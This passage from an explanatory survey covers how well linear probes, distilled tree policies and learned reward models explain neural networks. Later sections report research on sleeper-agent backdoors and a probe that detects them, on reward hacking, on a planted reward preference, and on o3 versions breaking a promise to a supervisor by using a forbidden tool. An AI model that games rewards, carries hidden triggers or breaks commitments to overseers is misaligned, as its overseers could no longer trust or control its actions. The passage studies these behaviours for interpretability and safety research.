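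In one run on the odd-or-even task, no linear probe could beat chance after 23 removals, but the network still solved the task. It presumably kept the parity in a form that linear probes can't read. Even a thorough removal therefore tests only whether the network needs what linear probes can find. Thorough removal is also hard in larger networks. Only 4 of 16 tests on pretrained networks reached chance before Jiang's limit of 256 directions.

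The layer where a property is easiest to read may not be the one where disturbing it does the most harm. In the pretrained network Mamba-130M, a probe for bracket depth was most accurate at layer 23, at 99%. Removing the probe's direction at that layer lowered the network's performance by less than one percentage point, while doing the same at layer 19 lowered it by 46 points.

### The features inside a truth probe

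Even when a probe's direction influences the network, the probe's weights can be a poor guide to how it does so. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that uses the activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to separate true from false statements almost perfectly. They told the model to answer factual questions incorrectly, then looked at what determined whether it said "True" or "False".

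They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate model that breaks activations down into thousands of features of which only a few are active at a time. If $f_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $d_i$ is its direction, the probe's score is approximately

$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features by the size of $w\cdot d_i$, the weight that the probe gives to each feature, and separately by gradient, which measures how much a small change in the feature would shift the network's preference between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. This is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but the other 88 features in the probe's top 100 were outside the top 100 by gradient.

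Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped up to 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The network kept giving valid "True" or "False" answers, so the flips weren't a sign that it had broken down.

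The gap between the shared and probe-only features was smaller in a stricter test. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and removed them on the other half, the shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. Further comparisons show where the probe's weights go wrong:

| What they removed | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
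| 16 features chosen by probe weight and activity together | 17.6% |
| 16 features ranked highly by both probe and network | 12.1% |
| 16 features with the largest probe weights | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The first row shows that the probe found a direction that affects the network's answers, so the paper's title overstates its result. The important features could not be read from the weights alone. A feature with a weight of 10 adds nothing to the probe's score if it is never active, while a feature with a weight of 2 and an activity of 5 adds 10. Taking activity into account nearly tripled the number of flips. The gradient ranking did no better than the weights, although it came from the network itself. These results come from one layer of one network. Nearly all the flips were from "True" to "False", so removing the features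 did not make the network more honest.

Tiwari and colleagues also found the Rashomon effect when they used ordinary logistic regression as the probe. Its accuracy on the training statements was at least 98% however strongly they penalised large weights, but the penalty changed which features got the most weight. Of all the features in the top 30 with either no penalty or the strongest one, only 7% were in both lists. A list of "the features that represent truth" taken from one of these probes would therefore mostly reflect the choice of penalty.

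Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, found an even sharper separation for toxicity. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, they traced which features contributed to a toxicity probe's score and which to the model's next word-piece. When they removed the features that mattered only to the probe, its average score fell from 103 to 41, but none of the model's next word-pieces changed. Removing the features that mattered only to the output changed the word-piece every time and barely affected the probe's score, which was 102.

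The separation was weaker for truthfulness. Removing the probe-only features changed a quarter of the word-pieces, and removing the shared ones changed two-thirds. The test also covered only the next word-piece, so the toxicity features could still affect a later part of the reply. A single unchanged word-piece is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't use a concept.

### Four claims behind one accuracy

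A probe can also succeed by reading something related to the property it is meant to detect. For example, to calculate $23\times17=391$ by hand, we first multiply the units to get $3\times7=21$. That product determines the last digit of the answer, 1, and the carry, 2, so a probe for the last digit could work by reading the product.

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested for this in three language models with 6–8 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange numbers in geometric shapes, such as circles and helices, and many people take such shapes as evidence that the network calculates with them. Kumar and colleagues divided this conclusion into four claims, each with its own test:

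- **Decodability:** the activations differ with the value of the quantity by more than chance.
- **Shape:** a named shape, such as a helix, fits the activations much better than a smooth curve does.
- **Ownership:** the evidence for the shape gets stronger when they remove the directions of related quantities. If it doesn't, they count the shape as inherited from those quantities.
- **Causal use:** removing the shape's directions changes the network's preference for the correct answer by more than removing random directions does.

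They ran the tests on many combinations of network, layer and arithmetic quantity. Of 1,620 combinations with unaltered activations, 89% were decodable. They could test ownership in 1,330 cases, which include repeats with rescaled or otherwise adjusted activations. Only 19% of the shapes belonged to the probe's target quantity, and only 46 cases passed all four tests.

The figure of 46 partly reflects strict rules, because a case had to clear a separate threshold at each stage. Some quantities also had little chance of passing. Since the product of the units digits fixes the last digit, the ownership test should class the last digit's shape as inherited, and it did so in all 30 cases. The decodability test, however, was easy to pass and did not require the probe to predict well on new problems. The exact drop from 89% to a few per cent therefore matters less than the finding that a case can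 pass the decodability test and fail the others.

Ownership and use were almost unrelated. Removing the shape's directions had a clear effect in 41% of the cases where the quantity owned its shape and in 42% of the cases where it didn't. Intervening on the last digit's directions can therefore change the answer even if the shape comes from the product of the units. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the network uses its representation of the last digit, when it may be using the product.

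### What a probe can support

A probe's accuracy supports a claim about information, namely that a probe of this kind can read this property from this layer on inputs like these. Good results on the controls, or a short code, support the stronger claim that the property is easy to read. Accuracy doesn't establish any of the three claims about a network that other surrogates aim to support. The probe doesn't predict the network's outputs, so it can't show that two models give the same outputs or depend on the inputs in the same way, and it doesn't reproduce the network's internal steps.

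Barez and colleagues consider probes suitable for comparing layers, for suggesting hypotheses to test by intervention, and for checking whether activations contain sensitive information. If a probe can recover a person's medical condition from stored activations, someone who steals those activations could recover it too, whether or not the network uses that information. A probe's failure to find a property is weaker evidence, because the activations may hold the property in a form the probe can't read.

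The truth probe on Llama-3-8B is 94% accurate, so a weighted sum of layer 12's activations separates most of the true statements in the test from the false ones. To claim that the network relies on this information, a researcher would have to remove it, train a new probe to confirm that it is gone, and compare the damage with that from removing random directions. They could also copy the activations along the probe's directions from a true statement into the network's run on a false one. If the answer moves towards "true", that part of the activations is enough to influence it. Kumar and colleagues' results suggest also checking related properties, such as whether a statement merely sounds familiar.

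A probe can be useful for prediction even if the network doesn't use what the probe reads. Barez and colleagues describe an example with "sleeper agents", language models that researchers had trained to behave badly when a trigger appeared, such as a particular year in the prompt. A linear detector compared activations with a direction derived from "yes" and "no" answers to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" It ranked inputs with the trigger above inputs without it more than 99% of the time, although its developers had used neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour to build it. A monitor that flags such inputs is valuable even if the direction has no influence on what the network does next.

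A monitor needs to keep predicting well on the inputs it will meet, and high accuracy in one test doesn't guarantee that. Tiwari and colleagues cite research in which accurate probes picked up the format of the task instead of the kind of reasoning they were supposed to detect. The sleeper agents may also be an easy case, because the trigger changed their activations so much that many directions would have revealed it. And if the network doesn't need the signal, further training could erase it without changing the behaviour the monitor is meant to catch.

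## Decision trees and other policies distilled from an agent

Unlike a probe, a distilled policy imitates the network's outputs, so we can measure its fidelity directly. In *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1996) turned classifiers into decision trees with an algorithm called TREPAN. They defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network give the same answer, which is still the usual measure in research on agents.

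Ordinary tree-growing algorithms have few examples left at the lowest branches, because each question splits the data. At each branch, TREPAN generates new inputs that fit all the answers so far, labels them with the network, and uses at least 1,000 examples to choose the next question. On four datasets, trees with at most 15 questions had a fidelity of 86–96% and were more accurate than trees fitted directly to the data. For heart disease, the network was right 84.5% of the time, the TREPAN tree 81.8%, and an ordinary tree 71.0%.

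TREPAN draws each feature of its invented inputs separately, as LIME does for tables, but the fidelity scores cover only real test examples.

*Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* distinguishes interpreting a network from using it to build a readable replacement. Extracting a tree can serve either purpose. A replacement has to be accurate, whereas an explanation has to be faithful to the network, so the same tree can be an excellent replacement for an agent but a poor explanation of it.

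### How VIPER works

Bastani and colleagues produced their Pong tree with an algorithm called VIPER. It uses the network's estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future score from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then playing as the network would.

1. Run the network for several games, and record each state and the action the network chose.
2. Draw a training sample from all the records so far, favouring states where the choice of action matters most.
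3. Fit a decision tree to the sample.
4. Let the tree play. In every state it reaches, query the network for the action it would have taken, and add this to the records.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the best tree.

For Pong, they did 80 rounds of 10 games each. The weight of a state in step 2 is

$$w(s)=V(s)-\min_a Q(s,a)$$

where $V(s)$ is the expected future score if the network chooses the action. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible move. Suppose that the worst move costs 0.01 points on average when the ball is far away, and a whole point when it is about to pass the paddle. VIPER then samples the urgent state 100 times as often.

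Without the weights, VIPER is essentially an older algorithm called DAgger. DAgger needed a tree of 7,967 nodes to play Pong perfectly, while VIPER needed 769.

The weights are better suited to a tree meant to play the game than to one meant to explain the network. They keep the tree small by letting it differ from the network in states where this loses few points, so the tree may give the wrong answer about what the network does in those states.

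Bastani and colleagues also prove that a policy with higher fidelity to the original can perform much worse than one with lower fidelity. Their example resembles a corridor with a prize down a side passage near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. The original policy walks left and turns into the passage. A copy that always walks left agrees with the original at every step except the turn, so it wins nothing. Another copy, which always walks right, disagrees with the original almost everywhere but wins nearly as much.

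### Why small disagreements compound

An agent's action helps determine the next state, whereas a classifier's decision about one loan applicant doesn't usually change who applies next. If the tree chooses a different action from the network even once, the two may face different situations for the rest of the game.

Suppose that a tree disagrees with its network on 2% of steps, independently at each step. The chance of at least one disagreement in 100 steps is

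$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 0.87$$

A tree with 98% fidelity would follow the network's whole path in only about 13% of 100-step games. If each step earned a point and any disagreement ended the game, the tree would average 42.5 points, compared with the network's 100.

Real disagreements are rarely independent. If the tree disagreed with the agent at every step of one game in 50 and nowhere else, the average would still be 2%, but 98% of games would match throughout. Many disagreements are also harmless, such as going round an obstacle on the other side. We can't tell from the per-step figure alone how the disagreements are spread across games or how many of them matter.

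If a tree learned only from the network's games, one disagreement with the network may take it to a state unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to disagree again. VIPER and DAgger reduce this problem by recording which actions the network would choose in states that the tree reaches. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches across roughly 40,000 distilled policies. On simple control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger produced policies that performed better than those made by copying the network's own games.

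To judge whether a tree can replace the network, we need to test it on the states it reaches when it is in control. But if the tree is meant to explain the network, we need the states that the network reaches, plus any changed situations the explanation is supposed to cover. Anyone reporting a fidelity score for an agent should therefore state which policy played the games that supplied the states.

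### Same action, same score, same reasons

A distilled policy can match the network's actions (its outputs), how those actions depend on the inputs, or its score. A matching score is weaker evidence about the network than matching actions, because very different ways of playing can earn the same score.

In Atari Pong, as with the two thermometers, two inputs are almost perfectly correlated. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their heights have a correlation of 99.9%. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a Pong network into a small tree in which one of the six tests used the opponent's height. When they replaced it with the ball's height, the tree played equally well. When they then changed the game so that the opponent stood still after returning the ball, the original tree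 played worse but the edited tree did not.

The two trees used different cues but got the same score in the ordinary game, so neither that score nor the original tree can show which cue the network used. Running the network in the changed game would test this directly.

A surrogate can also choose the same action as the agent in most states and still get a very different score. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) distilled agents that land a simulated spacecraft. For an agent trained with the DQN algorithm, a decision tree chose the same action in 78.0% of states but got only 45.6% of the agent's score. A logistic regression agreed in fewer states, 73.0%, but got 198.4% of the agent's score.

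Qian and colleagues conclude that score should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a replacement but not an explanation, because a surrogate that scores twice as high as the agent must be acting differently. High fidelity can also be trivial. One of their agents took the same action throughout the recorded Atari games, so every surrogate matched it.

### A power-grid controller

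In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) compared all three measures on one system. They trained a network to prevent overloads in a simulated grid with 14 substations by changing how equipment is connected. They then distilled it into a decision tree with 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 trees, using only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit.

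| | Network | Decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the network's top choice | – | 78.3% | 63.3% |
| Mean score | 4,530 | 5,584 | 5,581 |
| Episodes that lasted the full three weeks, out of 100 | 37 | 59 | 59 |
| Most important inputs | Line loading | Connections | Connections |

The forest agreed with the network much less often than the tree did, but the tree and forest had almost identical scores, and both beat the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that they beat it partly because the network was not fully trained and sometimes picked poor actions at random, whereas the tree and forest always pick the same action in the same state.

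The 78.3% is less impressive than it looks because, according to the paper, one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same switching action. If the test states were divided similarly, always choosing that action would match the network in at least 68% of them.

The last row of the table comes from shuffling inputs and measuring how much this disrupts each policy. The network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree on how equipment was currently connected. Dmitruka and Freivalds warn that this method needs care when inputs are correlated. Still, an operator who read the tree as an explanation of the network would probably conclude that the network depends mostly on connections, when the evidence suggests that it depends mostly on loads.

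This difference could matter if the same connections occurred under unusual electrical conditions. Dmitruka and Freivalds say the tree's rules may generalise poorly there, and the network might respond quite differently.

In other cases the distilled policy generalises better than the original network. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) distilled networks that drive a simulated racing car into short programs. The programs could drive more smoothly than the networks and transferred more easily to environments outside the training set. This makes the programs more useful to run, but a poor guide to how the networks would drive in those environments.

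The same caution applies when a language model turns the tree into prose. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distils an agent into a tree with DAgger and bases a natural-language explanation on the tree. The explanation can describe the agent's reasons only as well as the tree captures them, however fluent it is.

### What a proof about the tree proves

Decision trees are attractive for formal verification, which means proving that a system has some property in every possible case, not just in the cases tested. Each leaf of a tree covers a region of states with simple boundaries. If the environment's rules are also simple, a program called a solver can search all possible states for a failure.

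Bastani and colleagues distilled a network that plays a toy version of Pong, in which the opponent is a wall, into a tree with 31 nodes. The network and the tree both got perfect scores in 50 test games. They then used a solver to look for any starting state from which the tree would miss the ball. It found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle swung back and forth and could miss.

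The network did not have this fault, and Bastani and colleagues had no way of knowing whether it had other faults. They repaired the tree by adding one rule and then proved that the repaired tree never loses, but the proof doesn't cover the network.

A proof can carry over to the network if we know how often the two disagree. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, give a bound for this. They distilled networks that steer five simulated drones and exchange messages. Let $\varepsilon$ be the rate of disagreement per step and $H$ the number of steps. Then the probability of a bad event, such as a collision, satisfies

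$$p_{\text{network}}\le p_{\text{tree}}+H\varepsilon$$

To see why, we can start the tree and the network in the same state and give them the same chance events. Their paths are identical until they first disagree. So if the network has a collision that the tree avoids, they must have disagreed at some step, which has probability at most $H\varepsilon$.

The trees had a fidelity of 97.9%, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.021, and an episode lasted up to 200 steps. The bound is then about 4.2, which is useless because no probability exceeds 1. The analysis of the trees gave a collision probability of 0.3%, so proving that the network stays under the 1% safety limit would require $\varepsilon$ to be at most $0.007/200=0.000035$, or agreement on 99.9965% of steps. With five drones that can each disagree, the requirement is about five times stricter.

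Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that the bound is useless at these values, and instead ran the networks in 10,000 simulated episodes.

| Event | Model of the trees | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones capture all three targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The collision rates are close because only 7% of the disagreements occurred in states where a drone was within two cells of another, while 68% occurred in crowded areas, where communication is more complex.

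These simulations are good evidence that drones controlled by the networks rarely collide under the tested conditions, but that evidence does not depend on the trees. Farooq and Iqbal verified a probabilistic model of the trees, using data to estimate the behaviour of neighbouring drones, and they do not claim that the results are guaranteed upper bounds.

### Running the tree instead

An operator who runs the tree instead of the network, as Bastani and colleagues planned to do and as Rudin would advise, doesn't need a bound on how much the two disagree. The tree may perform worse than the network, though, by an amount that varies a great deal between tasks.

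| Task | Decision tree | Tree's score as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong (Bastani and colleagues) | 769 nodes | 100% |
| Simulated running robot (Bastani and colleagues) | 9,757 nodes | 96% |
| Power grid (Dmitruka and Freivalds) | 199 nodes | 123% |
| Spacecraft landing, PPO agent (Qian and colleagues) | – | 82% |
| Spacecraft landing, DQN agent (Qian and colleagues) | – | 46% |

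(PPO, like DQN, is a common training algorithm.)

Small trees can fail entirely on harder tasks. In Kohler and colleagues' 2024 experiments, 64-node trees matched or beat the network in six of eight Atari games but could not control two simulated legged robots. In their larger 2025 comparison, no distilled policy solved the Atari game Seaquest, whose states have 180 dimensions. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that a tree that approximates the original policy poorly tends to perform poorly too. An alternative is to train a tree on the task from the start, so that it doesn't have to imitate a strategy that suits a network better.

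Some trees that perform well are too big to read. Yuan, Barr and colleagues note in *Visual Exploration of Machine Learning Model Behavior with Hierarchical Surrogate Rule Sets* (2022) that trees may have to grow deep and large to imitate complex models, which defeats the purpose of a readable surrogate. The running robot's tree has 9,757 nodes, which is too many for a person to keep in mind, though a solver may be able to check them.

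Even a small tree can be hard to understand if its inputs are hard to interpret. For Atari games, Qian and colleagues' trees use 16 numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, so a typical branch tests whether feature 13 is at most 0.81. Using such a tree still requires running part of a neural network. Qian and colleagues tested whether 50 people could work out the tree's actions, but a person could follow the branches without understanding what the features represent in the game.

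When the inputs do have clear meanings, the operator can correct the tree by hand. According to Seaquest's manual, players should rescue divers, but the game gives no points for each diver they bring to the surface, and the network learned not to rescue them. In 2024, Kohler and colleagues added one line to a distilled program to make the player's submarine go up once it had collected a diver. The share of games in which the program saved at least one diver rose from 18.6% to 98.5%. The edit made the program a worse copy of the network, but that doesn't matter if the program runs in the network's place.

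A deployed tree still needs its own safety checks. In one power-grid episode, the tree kept the grid running for the full three weeks but briefly pushed a line more than 20% over its limit. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend adding hard limits on the tree's actions and a cautious fallback for unfamiliar states.

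## Reward models read as a guide to an agent's goals

A policy copied action by action describes what an agent does in the situations that its developers recorded. A reward function describes what the actions are supposed to achieve, so it might also predict what the agent would do in new situations, and it may be simpler. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) borrows an example from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a friend drives you to the airport through an unfamiliar city, you can predict that you will end up there without being able to predict any of the turns.

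Reward models are evidence about different things depending on how they were made. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements, then use it to train the agent. Reading this model explains the training signal, but not necessarily what the agent learned from it. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers start with a trained agent and infer a reward that would make its recorded behaviour a good choice. This reward is a surrogate fitted to the agent, but many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

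### Why behaviour does not determine a reward

An agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with each step's reward discounted by a further factor $\gamma$:

$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t$$

Now choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, with 0 for states that end the episode, and change the reward for moving from state $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$ to

$$r'_t=r_t+\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$$

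The new return is

$$G'=G+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})-\gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\big]=G+\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)=G-\Phi(s_0)$$

Potential shaping changes the reward so that the agent gains each state's potential $\Phi$ on arrival and loses it on departure, with the same discount. These added terms cancel except for the first and last, and the last is 0 because the episode has ended. The total discounted reward of every path from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount, so the best path is still the best.

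Suppose an agent goes from A to B and then to a goal, with $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Let $\Phi(B)=5$ and let $\Phi$ be 0 elsewhere.

| Step | Original reward | Change | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 | 4.5 |
| B to goal | 1 | 0.9 × 0 − 5 | −4 |
| **Return** | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = **0.9** | | 4.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = **0.9** |

The agent's best plan under the new rewards is still to go to the goal, though someone who read the rewards one by one would conclude that it wants to reach B and dislikes the goal. The agent gains 4.5 by moving from A to B, but the penalty for going back is 5, which is exactly 4.5 after one step's discount. Waiting at B brings a penalty of 0.5 a step.

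*Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022) explains that shaping a reward preserves the ranking of policies whatever the rules of the environment. No experiment on an ideal agent's choices could distinguish the original reward from the shaped one, so it makes no sense to ask which is the agent's real goal. The choice of reward can matter for agents that are still learning, because shaping makes some rewards easier to learn from than others.

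Other ambiguities affect what an ideal agent would do in a new situation. Suppose a lever opens either the left or the right door, with equal probability. Pulling the lever is worth 1 on average if either door gives a reward of 1, and also if the left door gives 2 and the right gives 0, so both rewards fit an agent that pulls it. If someone installs a second lever that always opens the right door, the first reward makes the levers equally good and the second makes the new lever worthless. Records of the old environment can't show which prediction is correct.

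### Reading a learned reward

Michaud and colleagues applied standard attribution methods to learned rewards in an easy case. They fitted neural networks directly to the true rewards of simple games, which should work better than learning from noisy human feedback. In one game, an agent had to reach a goal square in one of two corners. The gradients suggested that the network relied mainly on the picture after each move, although computing the true reward also requires the picture before it, because an agent standing on the goal hides it.

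They guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal was visible and 1 otherwise, and tested this with hand-edited pictures. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1. When they added a second goal, so that one remained visible after the agent had reached the other, the output was close to 0. This was good evidence about the reward network because it came from interventions on the network itself.

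Reading the learned reward was a poor guide to what an agent would do. In a new version of the game with two goals, the learned reward was badly wrong, but agents trained on it did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward. This was because the learned reward was still slightly higher when the agent reached a goal. Michaud and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a large positive number doesn't change the best policy, but swapping the rewards of the best and second-best states can change it completely. Attribution methods treat the multiplication as the bigger change.

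The wrong rule could still lead to bad behavior in other settings. If the game contained an object that removed all the goals, the learned reward function would reward the agent for going to it.

To deal with potential shaping, Jenner and Gleave simplify a reward before interpreting it. They search for the $\Phi$ that makes the reward as simple as possible, for example by bringing most of its values close to 0. In a 10-by-10 grid with a single rewarded square, they disguised the reward with several kinds of shaping, including random numbers. Their method recovered something close to the original each time.

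Simplicity depends on the standard chosen, though. On the path from A to B to the goal, setting $\Phi(A)=0.9$ and $\Phi(B)=1$ turns both original rewards into 0, a result that is very simple but hides the goal. Jenner and Gleave recommend showing the user several versions, each simplified by a different standard.

The method worked less well on rewards learned from preferences or demonstrations. These rewards stayed noisy after simplification, and the one inferred from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning was further from the true reward than the one learned from preferences. Shaping can't explain the remaining noise, so it probably reflects real errors in the learned rewards.

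### Rewards inferred from language models

To test whether inverse reinforcement learning can recover a language model's training goal, researchers need a model whose goal they know. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. The true reward came from a toxicity classifier. They then fitted a new reward, a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations, to score non-toxic outputs produced after this training higher than toxic outputs produced before it.

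The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84.15% accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger. These figures measure agreement with the sentences' labels, not with the true reward. The inferred rewards classified slightly better than the true reward did, so they can't have been exact copies of it. In a separate toy test on adjectives, the rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was only 0.40.

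Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of the rewards for the smaller model did similarly well (F1 scores above 0.80), but some gave toxic sentences large penalties and others gave non-toxic sentences large bonuses. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because it reflects the range of human preferences. The variety may help someone choosing a reward for a new model, but this model had been trained on one known reward, so here it reflects what the method could not determine about that reward.

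They also trained new models on the inferred rewards. The smaller model's chance of producing a toxic output was 12.4% before reinforcement learning, 6.7% after training on the true reward and 6.2% after training on the inferred one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7%, 22.2% and 22.3%. The match for the larger model is weak evidence, since even the true reward hardly changed its behaviour.

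Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, used a Bayesian method that keeps a whole distribution over possible rewards. If $\theta$ is a list of weights and $\Delta\phi$ is the difference in features between an output from the trained model and one from the original model, the probability that the first is better is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,\theta\cdot\Delta\phi}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant. The method begins with a broad distribution over $\theta$ and narrows it as it receives more pairs of outputs. A wide distribution warns the auditor that very different rewards still fit.

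For a model with a billion parameters, Bou and colleagues compared one round of inference with five, each starting from the result of the last. The logarithm of their measure of the distribution's spread was −196 with one round and −897 with five, although accuracy was similar. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whether the data are used all at once or in five parts, so the extra narrowing must come from additional data or from the approximations in the method. A narrow distribution also doesn't show that the reward has the right form, because it could be concentrated around the best weighted sum of these features even if the model's behaviour depends on something else.

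The narrowing did have practical benefits. A model trained on the reward from the first round learned to avoid toxic words by repeating itself, drifting off topic or breaking off mid-sentence. Models trained on rewards from later rounds wrote fluently, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did in training with the true reward. Helpfulness was harder to recover than toxicity. The inferred reward scored the trained model's answer above the original's 72.5% of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9% for one with 8 billion.

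Later methods try to learn more from the same kind of data. Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, focus on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally, and report better results on toxicity than earlier methods. *IR³* (2026) breaks the inferred reward into features and looks for any that suggest the model is exploiting flaws in its training.

In all these tests, training a new model on the inferred reward shows that the reward can produce similar behaviour. It doesn't show that the original model pursues that reward, because other rewards could produce the same behaviour.

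### From the training reward to the trained model

When a reward model comes from human preferences, we can read it directly, but we still need to know how much of it the agent learns. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a readable reward can predict behaviour. The researchers turned Anthropic's published principles for its Claude models into a list of criteria, such as "overstates certainty", and used 89 of them. A language model scored each answer on each criterion, and the reward was a weighted sum of the scores.

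They then changed one or two weights at a time and trained three models on the answers that each version of the reward preferred. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones made all three models more conservative, even on political topics left out of the training. A larger weight on helpfulness produced more helpful answers and also more harmful ones. They also found from the weights that one fitted reward mistakenly favoured sycophancy, which the principles discourage. Penalising sycophancy made the models less likely to change their rating of a text to match the user's opinion.

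The link from reward to behaviour was unusually direct in these experiments. Gaebler and colleagues used the reward to pick the best of several existing answers, then trained the model to imitate those answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers and may find ones that exploit flaws in the reward. Gaebler and colleagues say their results do not settle this case.

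In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) tested ordinary reinforcement learning by planting a preference in the reward model. In 1% of the training examples, a marker in a document made the feedback favour answers with a stylistic quirk, such as a string of emojis. The reward models clearly learned this preference, scoring the quirk 0.48 higher on one dataset and 0.53 higher on another when the marker was present. In the trained language models, the marker made the quirk only about 8% and 13% more likely (log-probability increases of about 0.08 and 0.12).

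The paper's figure of 17–23% for how much of the signal reached the trained model means little, because it compares measurements made on different scales. The detection rate is more useful. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of models trained without the documents, the test detected the preference in 67% of the affected models on the first dataset and 60% on the second. Someone who had examined only the reward model would have expected the preference in all of them.

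One reason for weak transmission is that developers usually penalise a model for moving far from its starting point. The starting point also affects how quickly the model learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model can rank answers very accurately and still train a language model slowly, if it gives nearly the same score to all the answers the language model currently writes. The same reward model can therefore work well for one language model and badly for another. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found in practice that some reward models did well on a benchmark and at picking the best of several answers, but gave worse results in reinforcement learning because they were built on a different language model or trained on different prompts.

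Small differences in reward can also have large effects on behaviour. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that training on a flawed reward can make behaviour change abruptly. If two answers score 0.50 and 0.51 and training makes the model always give the higher-scoring one, raising the lower score by 0.02 changes which answer it gives.

Developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model, so it can reflect that model's biases as well as the preferences they collected. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences in the values of reward models to differences between the Llama and Gemma models they were built on.

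A reward for one situation can also affect behaviour in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that, starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly used metaphors about goblins and gremlins, partly because training for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality had unintentionally given them high rewards. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and that a feedback loop in training spread the habit to other modes. Inspecting the reward could have revealed that it favoured these metaphors, but not how far the habit would spread.

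### When an agent learns a different goal

An agent can also earn high rewards in training while learning a different goal from the one being rewarded. In one example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin in a video game, and it learned to run to the right. Both goals led to the same behaviour as long as the coin was at the right-hand end of the level.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result in small language models. Some models trained on maths questions in which reward correlated with the answer's position learned to choose option A. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test not used in training, versions of one model trained this way chose A for about 72–80% of questions, compared with 24–32% for versions trained without the bias. The effect was weaker in some other models.

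A harder case is an agent whose goal is to get a high score from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. If the grader rewards honesty, a model that values honesty and a model that aims for a high score will both be honest, so we can't tell which one we have from the reward or from the model's behaviour in training.

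They solved this by changing what the model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what was rewarded, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

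Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
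|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

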